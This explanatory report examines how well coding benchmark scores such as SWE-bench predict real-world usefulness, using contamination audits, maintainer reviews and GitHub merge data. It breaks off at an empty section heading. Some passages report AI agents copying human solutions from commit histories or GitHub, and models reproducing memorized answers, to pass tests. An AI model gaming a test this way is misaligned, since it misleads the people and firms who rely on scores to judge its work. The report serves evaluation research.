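# Checking coding benchmark scores against market and deployment outcomes

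## What coding benchmarks measure and why their scores need outside checks

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of software tasks that researchers use to score AI agents, usually by running tests on the code the agents write. An agent is a language model that can open files, edit them and run commands without a person involved at each step. An agent's score is the share of tasks it passes. AI companies publish these scores when they release a model. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that firms use them to decide which tools to buy. Forecasters also extrapolate from them to estimate how soon AI will automate programming.

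The best-known family of coding benchmarks is SWE-bench. Jimenez and colleagues introduced it in *SWE-bench* (2023) with 2,294 problems, of which the strongest model they tested, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96%. By June 2026, according to a table in R&D World (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 solved 95.5% of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that human engineers had screened. The problem sets differ, but the models clearly improved a great deal. It is much less clear how much of that improvement carries over to programmers' paid work, and more scores of the same kind cannot settle that. An external check compares a benchmark score with an outcome measured outside the benchmark, such as a client's willingness to pay for the finished work.

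### One task, from issue to verdict

Many open-source projects, whose code anyone may read, keep their code on the website GitHub. A user who finds a fault opens an issue, which is a written report of the problem. Somebody then writes a fix and submits it as a pull request, a proposed change to the code that a maintainer (one of the people in charge of the project) merges or declines. SWE-bench is built from these records. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) describes how its builders collected merged pull requests from popular projects and kept those that answered a real issue and also changed the project's tests. They then confirmed that the tests failed before the fix and passed after it.

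One of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, django-11099, is to fix a bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites. The bug allows usernames to end with a line break. Django checks each new username against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which permits letters, digits and a few punctuation marks. In Python's pattern language, the final dollar sign matches either the end of the text or the spot just before a closing line break, so Django accepts "alice" followed by a line break. The human programmer replaced the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only the very end, in two places in one file. This original, merged change is the task's golden patch.

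The agent receives the issue text and a copy of the code from before the fix, but not the golden patch or the tests. It works inside a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, files and repeated attempts. The research group Epoch AI describes a simple scaffold on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. The model takes one action, such as running a command or editing a file, then sees the output and a reminder of how much of its budget is left before taking the next action. Epoch AI cuts off network access and deletes any project history dated after the issue, because that history contains the human solution.

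When the agent stops, a program called the grader applies the agent's patch to the old code and runs two sets of tests, defined in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the golden patch is applied. For the Django issue, such a test would submit a username ending in a line break and check that it is rejected. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the golden patch, and check that the agent's patch hasn't broken existing behavior. For example, "alice" must still be a valid username. The agent gets credit only if every test in both sets passes, and no human reads the code. The grader does not compare the agent's patch with the golden patch, so an agent that left the pattern alone and added a separate check for line breaks could also pass.

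### What a 60% score takes for granted

A 60% score implies that an agent would resolve 60% of the issues in real projects only if four conditions hold. The tasks must be typical of real issues. The grading must accept all proper fixes and no others. The agent must not have seen the answers before. The scaffold used in the evaluation must resemble the one a working programmer would use.

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are not typical of software engineering work. Brand and Denain (2025) reviewed the benchmark for Epoch AI in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* and found that Django alone supplies nearly half of the 500 tasks and that five of the twelve projects supply over 80%. Bug fixes make up 87% of the tasks, and half the issues date from 2020 or earlier. The screeners who built the set estimated that an experienced engineer who knew the code would need under 15 minutes for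 39% of the tasks, between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%, and more than four hours for only three tasks. Some of this follows from how the builders chose the tasks. Requiring a merged pull request with its own tests favours small, isolated bugs, and the human screening then removed issues with vague descriptions, which are a large part of what engineers deal with. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises when the tasks observed are not typical of the tasks of interest.

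The time estimates are also uncertain. The evaluation group METR paid engineers to fix four tasks estimated to take under 15 minutes, and the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Brand and Denain caution that the trial of six tasks in all is too small to prove much, and METR may have used engineers who did not know the code.

A patch can also pass without being a proper fix. The grader runs only the tests in the files that the original pull request touched, and Brand and Denain cite work by Wang and colleagues in which running the full test suite revealed that some passing patches broke other parts of the project. A maintainer might not merge a passing patch anyway, since maintainers also care about style, scope and whether they will have to maintain the code.

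The scaffold can greatly change a model's score. Brand and Denain report that DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools, while its maker reported 57.6% for the same model with a different scaffold called Agentless. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, raised its limits on how much text a model could process, and reported that scores rose significantly. A score therefore depends on the scaffold and the amount of text the model may process, as well as on the model itself.

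### Ranking, level and rate

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long ago. A test of clerical aptitude is useful to an employer only if people who score well on it also do well in the office. To check this, psychologists compare test scores with a separate measure of the outcome they care about, such as supervisors' ratings a year later. They call that measure the criterion, and the closeness of the match is the test's criterion validity. The criterion is also imperfect, because supervisors have favourites and an employer has ratings only for the people it hired.

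Criterion validity for a coding benchmark covers ranking, level and rate of progress. The ranking is right if higher-scoring models are more useful in practice. The level is right if a model that scores 60% succeeds about 60% of the time outside the benchmark. The rate of progress is right if performance in practice improves as quickly over a year as benchmark scores do.

A benchmark can measure one of these well and another badly. In an invented example, three successive models score 40%, 60% and 80%, and clients accept 10%, 15% and 20% of their work. The scores rank the models correctly but are four times as high as the acceptance rates. They also give the right proportional rate of improvement, since both score and acceptance double, but the wrong rate in percentage points, because scores rise by 40 points and acceptance by 10. If clients instead accepted 10%, 11% and 12%, the ranking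 would still be correct, but extrapolating from the scores would be badly misleading, because acceptance would rise by only a fifth while scores doubled.

A firm choosing between two models needs their ranking, a firm deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised needs the level of its ability, and a forecaster needs, most of all, the rate of improvement. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published in March 2025, METR proposed measuring ability by the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated probability, often 50%. METR records how long skilled people take over each task, fits a curve that gives a model's chance of success at each length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR calculated that, on such a trend, misjudging the level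 by a factor of ten would move the predicted arrival of a capability by only about two years.

When METR repeated its analysis on SWE-bench Verified, the length of tasks that models could complete doubled every three months or less, instead of every seven. METR suspected that this was partly because the human time estimates leave out the time an engineer needs to get to know the code, which affects short tasks most. The way human time was estimated may therefore have more than doubled the apparent speed of progress.

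### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, with three reviewers per problem, and keeping 500. It stopped using the benchmark in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks, 27.6% of the set, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task. In at least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks, they found faults in the tests or the description that made the task extremely difficult or impossible, even for a very capable model or person.

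The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests so strict that they rejected working solutions. One task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, is to show type hints in the diagrams that pylint draws. The tests begin by importing `get_annotation`, a function that the human author created but the issue never mentions. An agent that solves the problem without creating a function of that name fails before any test runs. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One task from the mathematics library sympy describes a single bug, but the original pull request fixed three, and its tests check all three. Agents often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two.

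Faults of this sort push scores down. The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it picked because a model had trouble with them. The 82 flawed tasks are about 16% of all 500, and the true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Even 16% is well above the 5 to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated after inspecting 40 of the tasks that every leading agent failed. Tests that are too lenient let agents pass, so most of them would be among the tasks that o3 solved and OpenAI did not review.

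OpenAI's other finding suggests that scores can be too high, because models may have seen the golden patches in training. The projects behind SWE-bench are public, and AI companies train on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task, looking for details they could only have picked up in training. All three reproduced golden patches or exact wording from some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the identifier of the Django username task, produced the old pattern, the new pattern and the right line numbers. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that Django had introduced in a later release and that the issue did not explicitly require.

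OpenAI found that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen, but it didn't publish an estimate of how many points this added to their scores. The number of flawed tasks allows a rough estimate. If 82 tasks are flawed, at most 418 are sound, and an agent that solved every sound task and no flawed one would score 83.6%. Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, or about 478 tasks, so at least 60 or so of its passes must be on tasks that OpenAI's reviewers judged nearly impossible. Good guesses about a project's naming habits could account for some of these passes, but memorized answers seem the more likely explanation for many of them.

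OpenAI advised other developers to move to SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark with longer tasks, 731 of which are public. Within months, it withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. This second audit most likely dates from the summer of 2026, because it cites a top score of 80.3%, the figure R&D World listed for Claude Mythos 5 in June, and by early September OpenAI was launching a model without any SWE-bench result. Scores on the public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

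This time OpenAI screened the entire public set. An automated filter read the prompts, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents that could run the code investigated each task and a researcher made the final call, confirming 200 as broken (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five engineers examined each task and counted 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of roughly 30%. The reviews again found overly strict tests and missing requirements, along with misleading prompts and tests that cover so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix passes. That last fault makes agents look better than they are, and the first audit was poorly placed to catch it. The engineers named it as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks and the AI reviewers in 4.1%, the largest difference between the two reviews.

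OpenAI had a stake in how SWE-bench Pro was judged, because its GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% when Claude Mythos 5 scored 80.3%. But *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the whole set that found 15 to 24% of tasks unsolvable, either because they were ambiguous or because the tests required the exact class names used in the original code. That is lower than OpenAI's 30%, but a count of unsolvable tasks excludes those whose tests are too lenient. Without the lenient tests, OpenAI's two counts fall to 23 to 25%, so the audits are closer than their headline figures suggest.

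The same arithmetic as before shows that lenient tests and leaks affected this score too. A score of 80.3% means 587 tasks passed. The AI reviewers counted only 531 sound tasks and the engineers counted 482, so at least 56 or 105 of the passes were on broken tasks, depending on the count. Lenient tests can explain 30 of the 56, or 69 of the 105. The rest were on tasks that a correct solution should have had trouble passing. One known way to pass such tasks is to copy the solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the logs of past changes that came with the code.

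Strict tests lower the score, while leaks and lenient tests raise it. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, and the balance probably shifts over time. A strict test is equally strict for every model, but exposure to the answers can grow with each round of training, and OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected exposure. If so, the rate of progress is the least reliable thing to infer from the benchmark. Rankings are also less reliable where one company's training data contained more of the answers than another's. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard come with an audit trail that includes audit results, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaks, and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. That would help correct the level of the scores, but it would not make the tasks more typical of programmers' work.

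### What laboratories report in late 2026

The laboratories have largely stopped reporting SWE-bench scores. Neither OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), nor Anthropic's, *Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026), gives one. Both report FrontierCode, a private benchmark by Cognition, the company that sells the coding agent Devin. In *GPT-6 Astra is now available in Devin* (2026), Cognition describes it as grading real engineering tasks on quality and mergeability, an attempt to build a maintainer's standards into the score. The table adds three results that Artificial Analysis published in October in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). A dash means these pages give no figure.

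| Benchmark | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1% | 45.5% | 42.8% | 41.1% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | – | 56% | 53.3% | 51% |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 69.9% | 62.3% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | – | – | 57.9% | 64% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | – | – | 74.1% | – |

The FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE figures come from Anthropic. OpenAI supplied the GPT-6 Astra figures on the other three, and Artificial Analysis the rest.

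These scores leave far more room for improvement than the old ones did, but they raise the same three validity questions about score levels, model rankings and test setup. GPT-6 Astra's score drops by more than ten points between one version of FrontierCode and the next, although the model is unchanged. How models compare also depends heavily on the benchmark. OpenAI's own table puts Google's small Gemini 3.8 Flash within 0.3 points of GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE but nearly 39 points behind it on Terminal-Bench, which sets tasks in a command-line terminal. The setup still matters as well. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode with an added instruction to follow the project's conventions and aim for mergeable code, though it states that it did not tune the wording to the benchmark.

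OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports the company's statement that Sol nearly matches Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Astra gained five points over its predecessor on the firm's general index but none on its index for coding agents, where Sol lost three points. The coding index therefore showed no progress over two months. Astra may not have improved at coding, or it may have improved in ways that the index does not measure.

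Some of the heaviest users have stopped relying on public scores. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, created its own benchmark, CursorBench, after noticing that public scores no longer matched developers' reception of new models. One of its tasks consists of a pasted error trace and the single word "fix". The account is weak evidence because it is a customer story from a company that sells models to Cursor, and it doesn't quantify the mismatch. CursorBench's tasks may be closer to what engineers type, but a high score still has to be compared with something outside the benchmark.

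### Where outside evidence comes from

One kind of evidence comes from maintainers' decisions on agents' pull requests, usually measured by the merge rate, the share of pull requests they merge. A second comes from studies in which researchers compare developers' work with and without AI to calculate the uplift, the factor by which AI raises a person's speed or output. A third comes from paid freelance projects, such as those in the Remote Labor Index. In *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety reports the index's automation rate, the share of projects where evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The last kind is market data on what firms spend on coding agents and how many programmers they hire, although interest rates, fashion and many other factors also affect those figures.

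## Maintainers review code that passed the tests

SWE-bench Verified uses tests in place of a maintainer's judgment, so one external check is to ask maintainers whether they would merge the agents' code. The most complete attempt so far is METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026). Four maintainers reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written for benchmark tasks, and rejected about 60% of those that had passed the tests. They also rejected about a third of the original human patches, so not every rejection means that the agent's code was bad.

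### How METR ran the review

METR recruited the maintainers by cold email. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. These are three of the benchmark's twelve projects and supply 95 of its 500 tasks. The agents passed about the same share of these 95 tasks as of all 500, so the sample does not seem unusually easy or hard.

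The patches came from runs that Epoch AI had stored for five models: the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet from mid-2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. The maintainers reviewed all 265 patches that passed the tests and 31 that failed. In its main analysis, METR counted every failing patch as a rejection, so the raw merge rate cannot be higher than the test score. The study can only show how much lower it is.

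METR uploaded each patch as a pull request to a private copy of the project, restored to its state at the time of the issue. The maintainers accepted the patch or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable. They knew that humans had written some of the patches, but METR did not tell them which.

METR asked the maintainers to review the patches as they normally would, with two exceptions. They were to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any. They also had to work without continuous integration, the tools that automatically run tests and style checks on each pull request, because these no longer worked on the old code. Instead, METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader.

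Each maintainer saw several solutions to the same issue, which could have made them stricter or more lenient as they went along. METR found no sign of either. Acceptance rose by 1.6 percentage points from one round of reviews to the next, with a standard error of 3.7.

### Maintainers also reject human patches

METR added 47 golden patches to the pull requests. Maintainers of the same projects had already merged these patches, yet METR's reviewers accepted only 68% of them. Most of the rejected patches were close to acceptable. On average, the reviewers rated the golden patches 90% of the way to mergeable, and they rated about 85% of them at 80% or more. METR concludes that the last step of a review is partly a matter of taste.

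To allow for this, METR divides each model's merge rate by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted merge rate is 34/68, or 50%. Test scores need no adjustment because every golden patch passes the tests.

After the adjustment, test scores exceed merge rates by 24.2 percentage points on average (standard error 2.7). Without it the gap is 34.9 points (standard error 2.2). The averages behind these gaps follow from the gaps themselves. If *A* is the average test score and *M* the average raw merge rate, then

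*A* − *M* = 34.9 and *A* − *M*/0.68 = 24.2,

which gives *M* ≈ 23% and *A* ≈ 58%. The agents passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks, and maintainers would have merged their work on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. Among passing patches alone, maintainers accepted roughly 40%, which the adjustment raises to 58%. METR's headline, that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches, falls between the raw and adjusted figures.

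Dividing by 68% gives the true share of good patches only if maintainers accept good patches 68% of the time and never accept bad ones. If they also accepted one bad patch in ten, about 51% of passing patches would be good, instead of 58%. The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches, which gives a 95% interval of about 55% to 81%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Over that range, the adjusted gap would vary from about 16 to 30 points, which is still large at the lower end.

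METR also tried a more lenient standard, which counted a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to mergeable. The raw gap was still 23.8 points (standard error 2.0), so maintainers' fussiness over minor problems can't explain most of the difference.

### Why maintainers turned patches down

METR sorted rejections by their main reason. The mildest was poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Patches that broke other parts of the project were more serious, and patches that did not fix the reported problem or had bugs of their own were the most serious.

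The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both the tests and maintainer review, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the problem. Claude Opus 4 gained little in merge rate over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

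Merge rates miss some progress. A patch that fails its tests and one that needs ten minutes of tidying both count as rejections, but the second is far more useful to a maintainer.

An earlier study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), suggested a reason for the gap. AI companies increasingly train models by rewarding them for passing automatic checks, so models may improve fastest at whatever such checks can measure. Clear documentation is much harder to check automatically than a correct return value. If this is right, the gap should shrink once companies find good ways to grade quality automatically, for example by using other language models as judges.

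### A large gap with an uncertain trend

METR repeated its comparison for each project, and for only the models that had the best scores when they came out, which leaves out GPT-5. A positive number in the last column means test scores rose faster than merge rates. Standard errors are in parentheses.

| Comparison | Average gap (points) | Growth of the gap (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| All models, adjusted | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
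| All models, raw | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| State-of-the-art models only, adjusted | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn, adjusted | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx, adjusted | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest, adjusted | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap in level appears in every row and is at least about four times its standard error, but its size varies a lot between projects. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so these data can't distinguish a strict project from a strict reviewer.

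The difference in trend is much less certain, and METR considers the evidence for it weak. Across all models, the adjusted merge rate improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, which is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. Leaving out GPT-5 shrinks the difference to 4.1 points and more than doubles the standard error. In scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than test scores, though this difference could also be noise.

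Even if the 9.6 points are real, they may not mean that maintainers' opinion of passing patches got worse. Applied to the yearly changes, the method used above for the averages gives a rise of about 28 points a year in test scores and 18 in adjusted merge rates. If maintainers had accepted a constant 58% of passing patches, adjusted merge rates would have risen by 58% of 28, or about 16 points a year, and the gap would have widened by 12. The observed widening was slightly smaller. The data fit a constant discount on test scores, under which the benchmark overstates the level of ability but gets the proportional rate of improvement about right.

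METR also converted both measures into 50% time horizons.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon falls from 50 minutes to 8 when maintainers do the grading. The exact figures are uncertain because the benchmark's task lengths are only rough ranges, and several of the horizons lie outside the lengths that the data cover well. METR also seems to have used the maintainers' raw decisions, which would make the maintainer horizons too short because maintainers reject a third of golden patches.

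In the table, GPT-5 ranks just ahead of Claude Opus 4 on the tests but behind it in maintainer review. These differences are small, but they fit METR's finding that GPT-5 wrote lower-quality code, which the test score does not reflect.

A sixfold difference in horizon is 2.6 doublings, or about a year and a half at METR's seven-month doubling time. Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, put the doubling time at three to six months, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. At that rate, even a tenfold gap would close quickly. Both calculations assume that the horizon based on maintainers' judgments grows as fast as the one based on automated tests. METR's data are too imprecise to show whether it does, since the 95% interval for the difference in doubling times runs from −158 to 2 months.

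### The claim that models stopped improving

Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* goes much further, arguing that the same merge rates show no improvement since early 2025 and that language models had not become better at programming for over a year. The post compares a rising straight line, a single step up in late 2024, and a flat line. It removes one model at a time, fits each shape to the other four, and measures how well the fit predicts the missing model. The flat line had the lowest error, with a Brier score (a form of squared error) of 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the rising line.

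The post is right that the merge rates show no clear rise during 2025, but the data are too limited to support its conclusion. The square roots of the three scores give typical errors of about 11.4, 10.8 and 10.0 percentage points, so all three shapes predict badly and differ by little more than a point. The test also puts the rising line at a disadvantage. Four of the five models came out between February and September 2025, and the other came out in June 2024. When the test removes that early model, it has to extend a line through four closely spaced points back by eight months, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the prediction.

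The flat line scored best, which should have raised doubts about the method. A flat line implies no improvement between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but METR reports a large one, and the blogger's own preferred shape includes it. With five data points, the method favours the simplest shape even when there is good reason to think it wrong.

METR's sample was also too small to detect the expected improvement. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of passing patches rose from 51 to 63, or about 13 percentage points. If maintainers kept accepting 40% of passing patches, the raw merge rate would rise by only about 5 points, while the standard error of a difference between two models on 95 tasks is about 6 points. The study could therefore easily have found a flat merge rate even if models were improving steadily.

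Commenters on the forum LessWrong objected to the choice of models in *Are LLMs not getting better?* The sample mixes Anthropic's mid-priced Sonnet models with its larger Opus, which obscures any trend among flagship models. It also ends just before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, with which many programmers noticed a jump in quality. The blogger acknowledged these reports but replied that people had reported similar jumps throughout 2025, and that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for newer models. This reply justifies caution about the newer models, but it doesn't show that the older ones had stalled.

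### One attempt, without feedback

The agents had a single attempt at each task. In ordinary work, a maintainer asks for changes and the contributor makes them, and most golden patches had presumably been through that process before being merged. METR therefore warns against using its results to compare AI with people. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that 15.4% of agents' merged pull requests in live projects had needed reviewers' feedback or commits from a person. An agent that could fix its style after one comment would do much better than it does in METR's study, particularly where code quality was the only complaint.

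METR thinks better prompts could solve many of the problems with quality and project standards, and it does not claim that the models lack the ability to satisfy maintainers. It advises forecasters to treat benchmarks as "one piece of evidence, rather than as decisive", but does not say they are useless for comparing models.

Some of the study's weaknesses would exaggerate the gap. The golden patches are in the projects' public history, so a maintainer might have recognized one and approved it for that reason. The true baseline would then be lower than 68%, and the agents' adjusted merge rates would be higher. At a baseline of 60%, for example, the adjusted gap would be about 20 points. Maintainers might also have recognized AI-written code by its style and judged it more harshly.

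Counting patches that failed the tests as rejections may also introduce error. OpenAI's audit found many tests that reject working solutions, so some of the agents' failures may have been good patches. To check this, METR used the 31 failing patches that the maintainers had reviewed. These patches covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch in only one of them. METR did not pick the patches at random, and with so few issues the true rate could be nearly 20%. Even then, the raw merge rate would rise by only about eight points, which would narrow the gap but not close it.

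The instruction to ignore missing tests has the opposite effect, because a real maintainer would often have asked for them. The effect of the lack of continuous integration is harder to judge, because automated style checks might have exposed more faults or let a contributor fix small ones before a maintainer saw them.

### An earlier study of harder tasks

In METR's August 2025 study, reviewers also considered tests and documentation. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis, taken from its trial of how AI affects developers' speed. The tasks had taken people between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. The human patches averaged over 500 lines, compared with about 17 changed lines for the golden patches in the later study.

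The agent passed the human authors' tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR staff, rather than the projects' maintainers, then reviewed 15 of its patches and judged none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, two had other code quality problems, and one did not correctly do what the task required.

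METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable, about a third of the time the original developer spent on the whole task. The average across all 15 patches was 42 minutes. These are rough guesses by people who did not write the original code, but they suggest that an unmergeable patch can still save time.

The gap between no merges out of four and the later study's 40% could be due to chance. If each patch had a 40% chance of acceptance, all four would still be rejected about one time in eight. The studies also used different standards. Every passing patch in the earlier study fell short on testing, which maintainers in the later study were told to overlook. METR points out that both projects are mature and have unusually high standards. A small company might accept the same code for an internal tool.

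METR also had to discard several runs in which the agent had found the original human solution on GitHub. Using real tasks instead of a benchmark does not by itself prevent leaks.

### What is known about 2026 models

The models in METR's review are now more than a year old, and nobody appears to have repeated the review with models from 2026. Three newer projects measure parts of what the maintainers judged, without having maintainers read each patch.

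The closest is Cognition's FrontierCode. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) cites METR's result as a reason for building it. More than 20 developers wrote tasks for open-source projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, and listed their requirements for a solution. Some requirements are blockers, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. The others add to the score according to their weight. Programs check behaviour, formatting and the size of the change, and a language model judges qualities such as readability.

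One task shows how a patch can work and still fail review. The agent must write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints warnings to a program's error output, and use it for every warning in the project. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. Users would see the same text, but if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero.

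When FrontierCode appeared in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Version 2.0 followed in October with larger tasks and 43% more blockers. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on version 2.0. Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%, and SWE-2 dropped from third to sixth among the eight models Cognition compared. Stricter standards can therefore change a ranking as well as lower the scores.

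These scores are averages of weighted points, not merge rates, and the maintainers set their requirements in advance instead of reading the agents' code. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* makes clear that the figures Epoch AI publishes for the benchmark also come from Cognition itself. FrontierCode also has no score for the human patches, which would be the counterpart to METR's 68%. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviews found mistakes in the original. Many of the human patches might therefore fail the benchmark too, and without their score it is hard to tell how far 45.5% is from what a good human contributor would score.

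*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses requests that reviewers made on real, merged pull requests, such as keeping a library compatible with older code. He and colleagues built 303 repair tasks around these requests, with one set of tests for the repair and another for the reviewer's request. Four language models produced 644 repairs that passed the first set, but 221 of them (34%) failed the second, even though the models had received the request in writing. The failure rate in ordinary work may well be lower, because the bugs are artificial and the benchmark includes only tasks in which a natural fix could violate the request. It also excludes requests about naming, formatting and documentation, which account for many rejections in practice.

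There is some evidence that newer agents have fewer of the faults METR saw in 2025. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined 6,728 passing patches by 18 recent models on SWE-bench Verified. The typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer, but 61% of the extra edits were tests and another 13% were documentation, both of which were missing from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches. Over 80% of the patches added or changed tests.

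To find out whether the rest of the code was necessary, the three Microsoft researchers removed each block of changes in turn and reran the benchmark's tests. On average, the tests needed 89% of the agents' blocks and 86% of the developers' to pass. By this measure, agents write about as little unnecessary code as developers do. But when Goel and colleagues added a check for behaviour that the tests miss, the developers' share of necessary code was 4.5 points higher than the agents'. They also found no correlation between a model's score on SWE-bench Verified and the share of its code that was necessary.

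Maintainers' approval is also an imperfect standard. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports on 30 changes that coding agents wrote to make software faster and that maintainers merged. Nine of them either produced no significant speedup or made the software slower.

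## Agent pull requests in live GitHub projects

METR's reviewers judged patches that nobody was going to use. In live GitHub projects, maintainers decide whether to merge agents' code into working software, and anyone can look up their decisions. But nobody assigned these tasks at random or hid who wrote the code, so a merge rate depends on who uses an agent, for what work and in whose project, as well as on the quality of the code.

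### The AIDev dataset

Much of the research draws on AIDev, a dataset that Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) introduced in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*. They searched GitHub for the traces that five agents leave. OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cursor begin the name of each branch (the working copy that holds a proposed change) with their own name. Devin submits from its own bot account, and Claude Code adds the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude". The search misses an agent's work if the user has removed the trace, so some of the "human" pull requests used for comparison probably contain AI-written code.

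The first version of the AIDev dataset contained 456,535 pull requests and ran to June 22, 2025. Codex, then five weeks old, accounted for 90% of them. AIDev has since grown to 932,791 pull requests from about 116,000 repositories (each holds one project's code and history). Many studies use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars. GitHub users give stars to projects they want to follow or recommend.

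Agents do most of their work outside popular projects. For *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) sampled about 112,000 pull requests from June to August 2025. They found that 75% of Codex's pull requests and 52% of Claude Code's were in repositories with no stars, compared with 41% of people's. Many of these repositories are presumably personal projects, where one person instructs the agent and merges the result. Codex and Claude Code had higher merge rates than people across all repositories in the sample, but every agent had a lower merge rate than people in the popular projects that Li and colleagues examined.

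### Merge rates by agent

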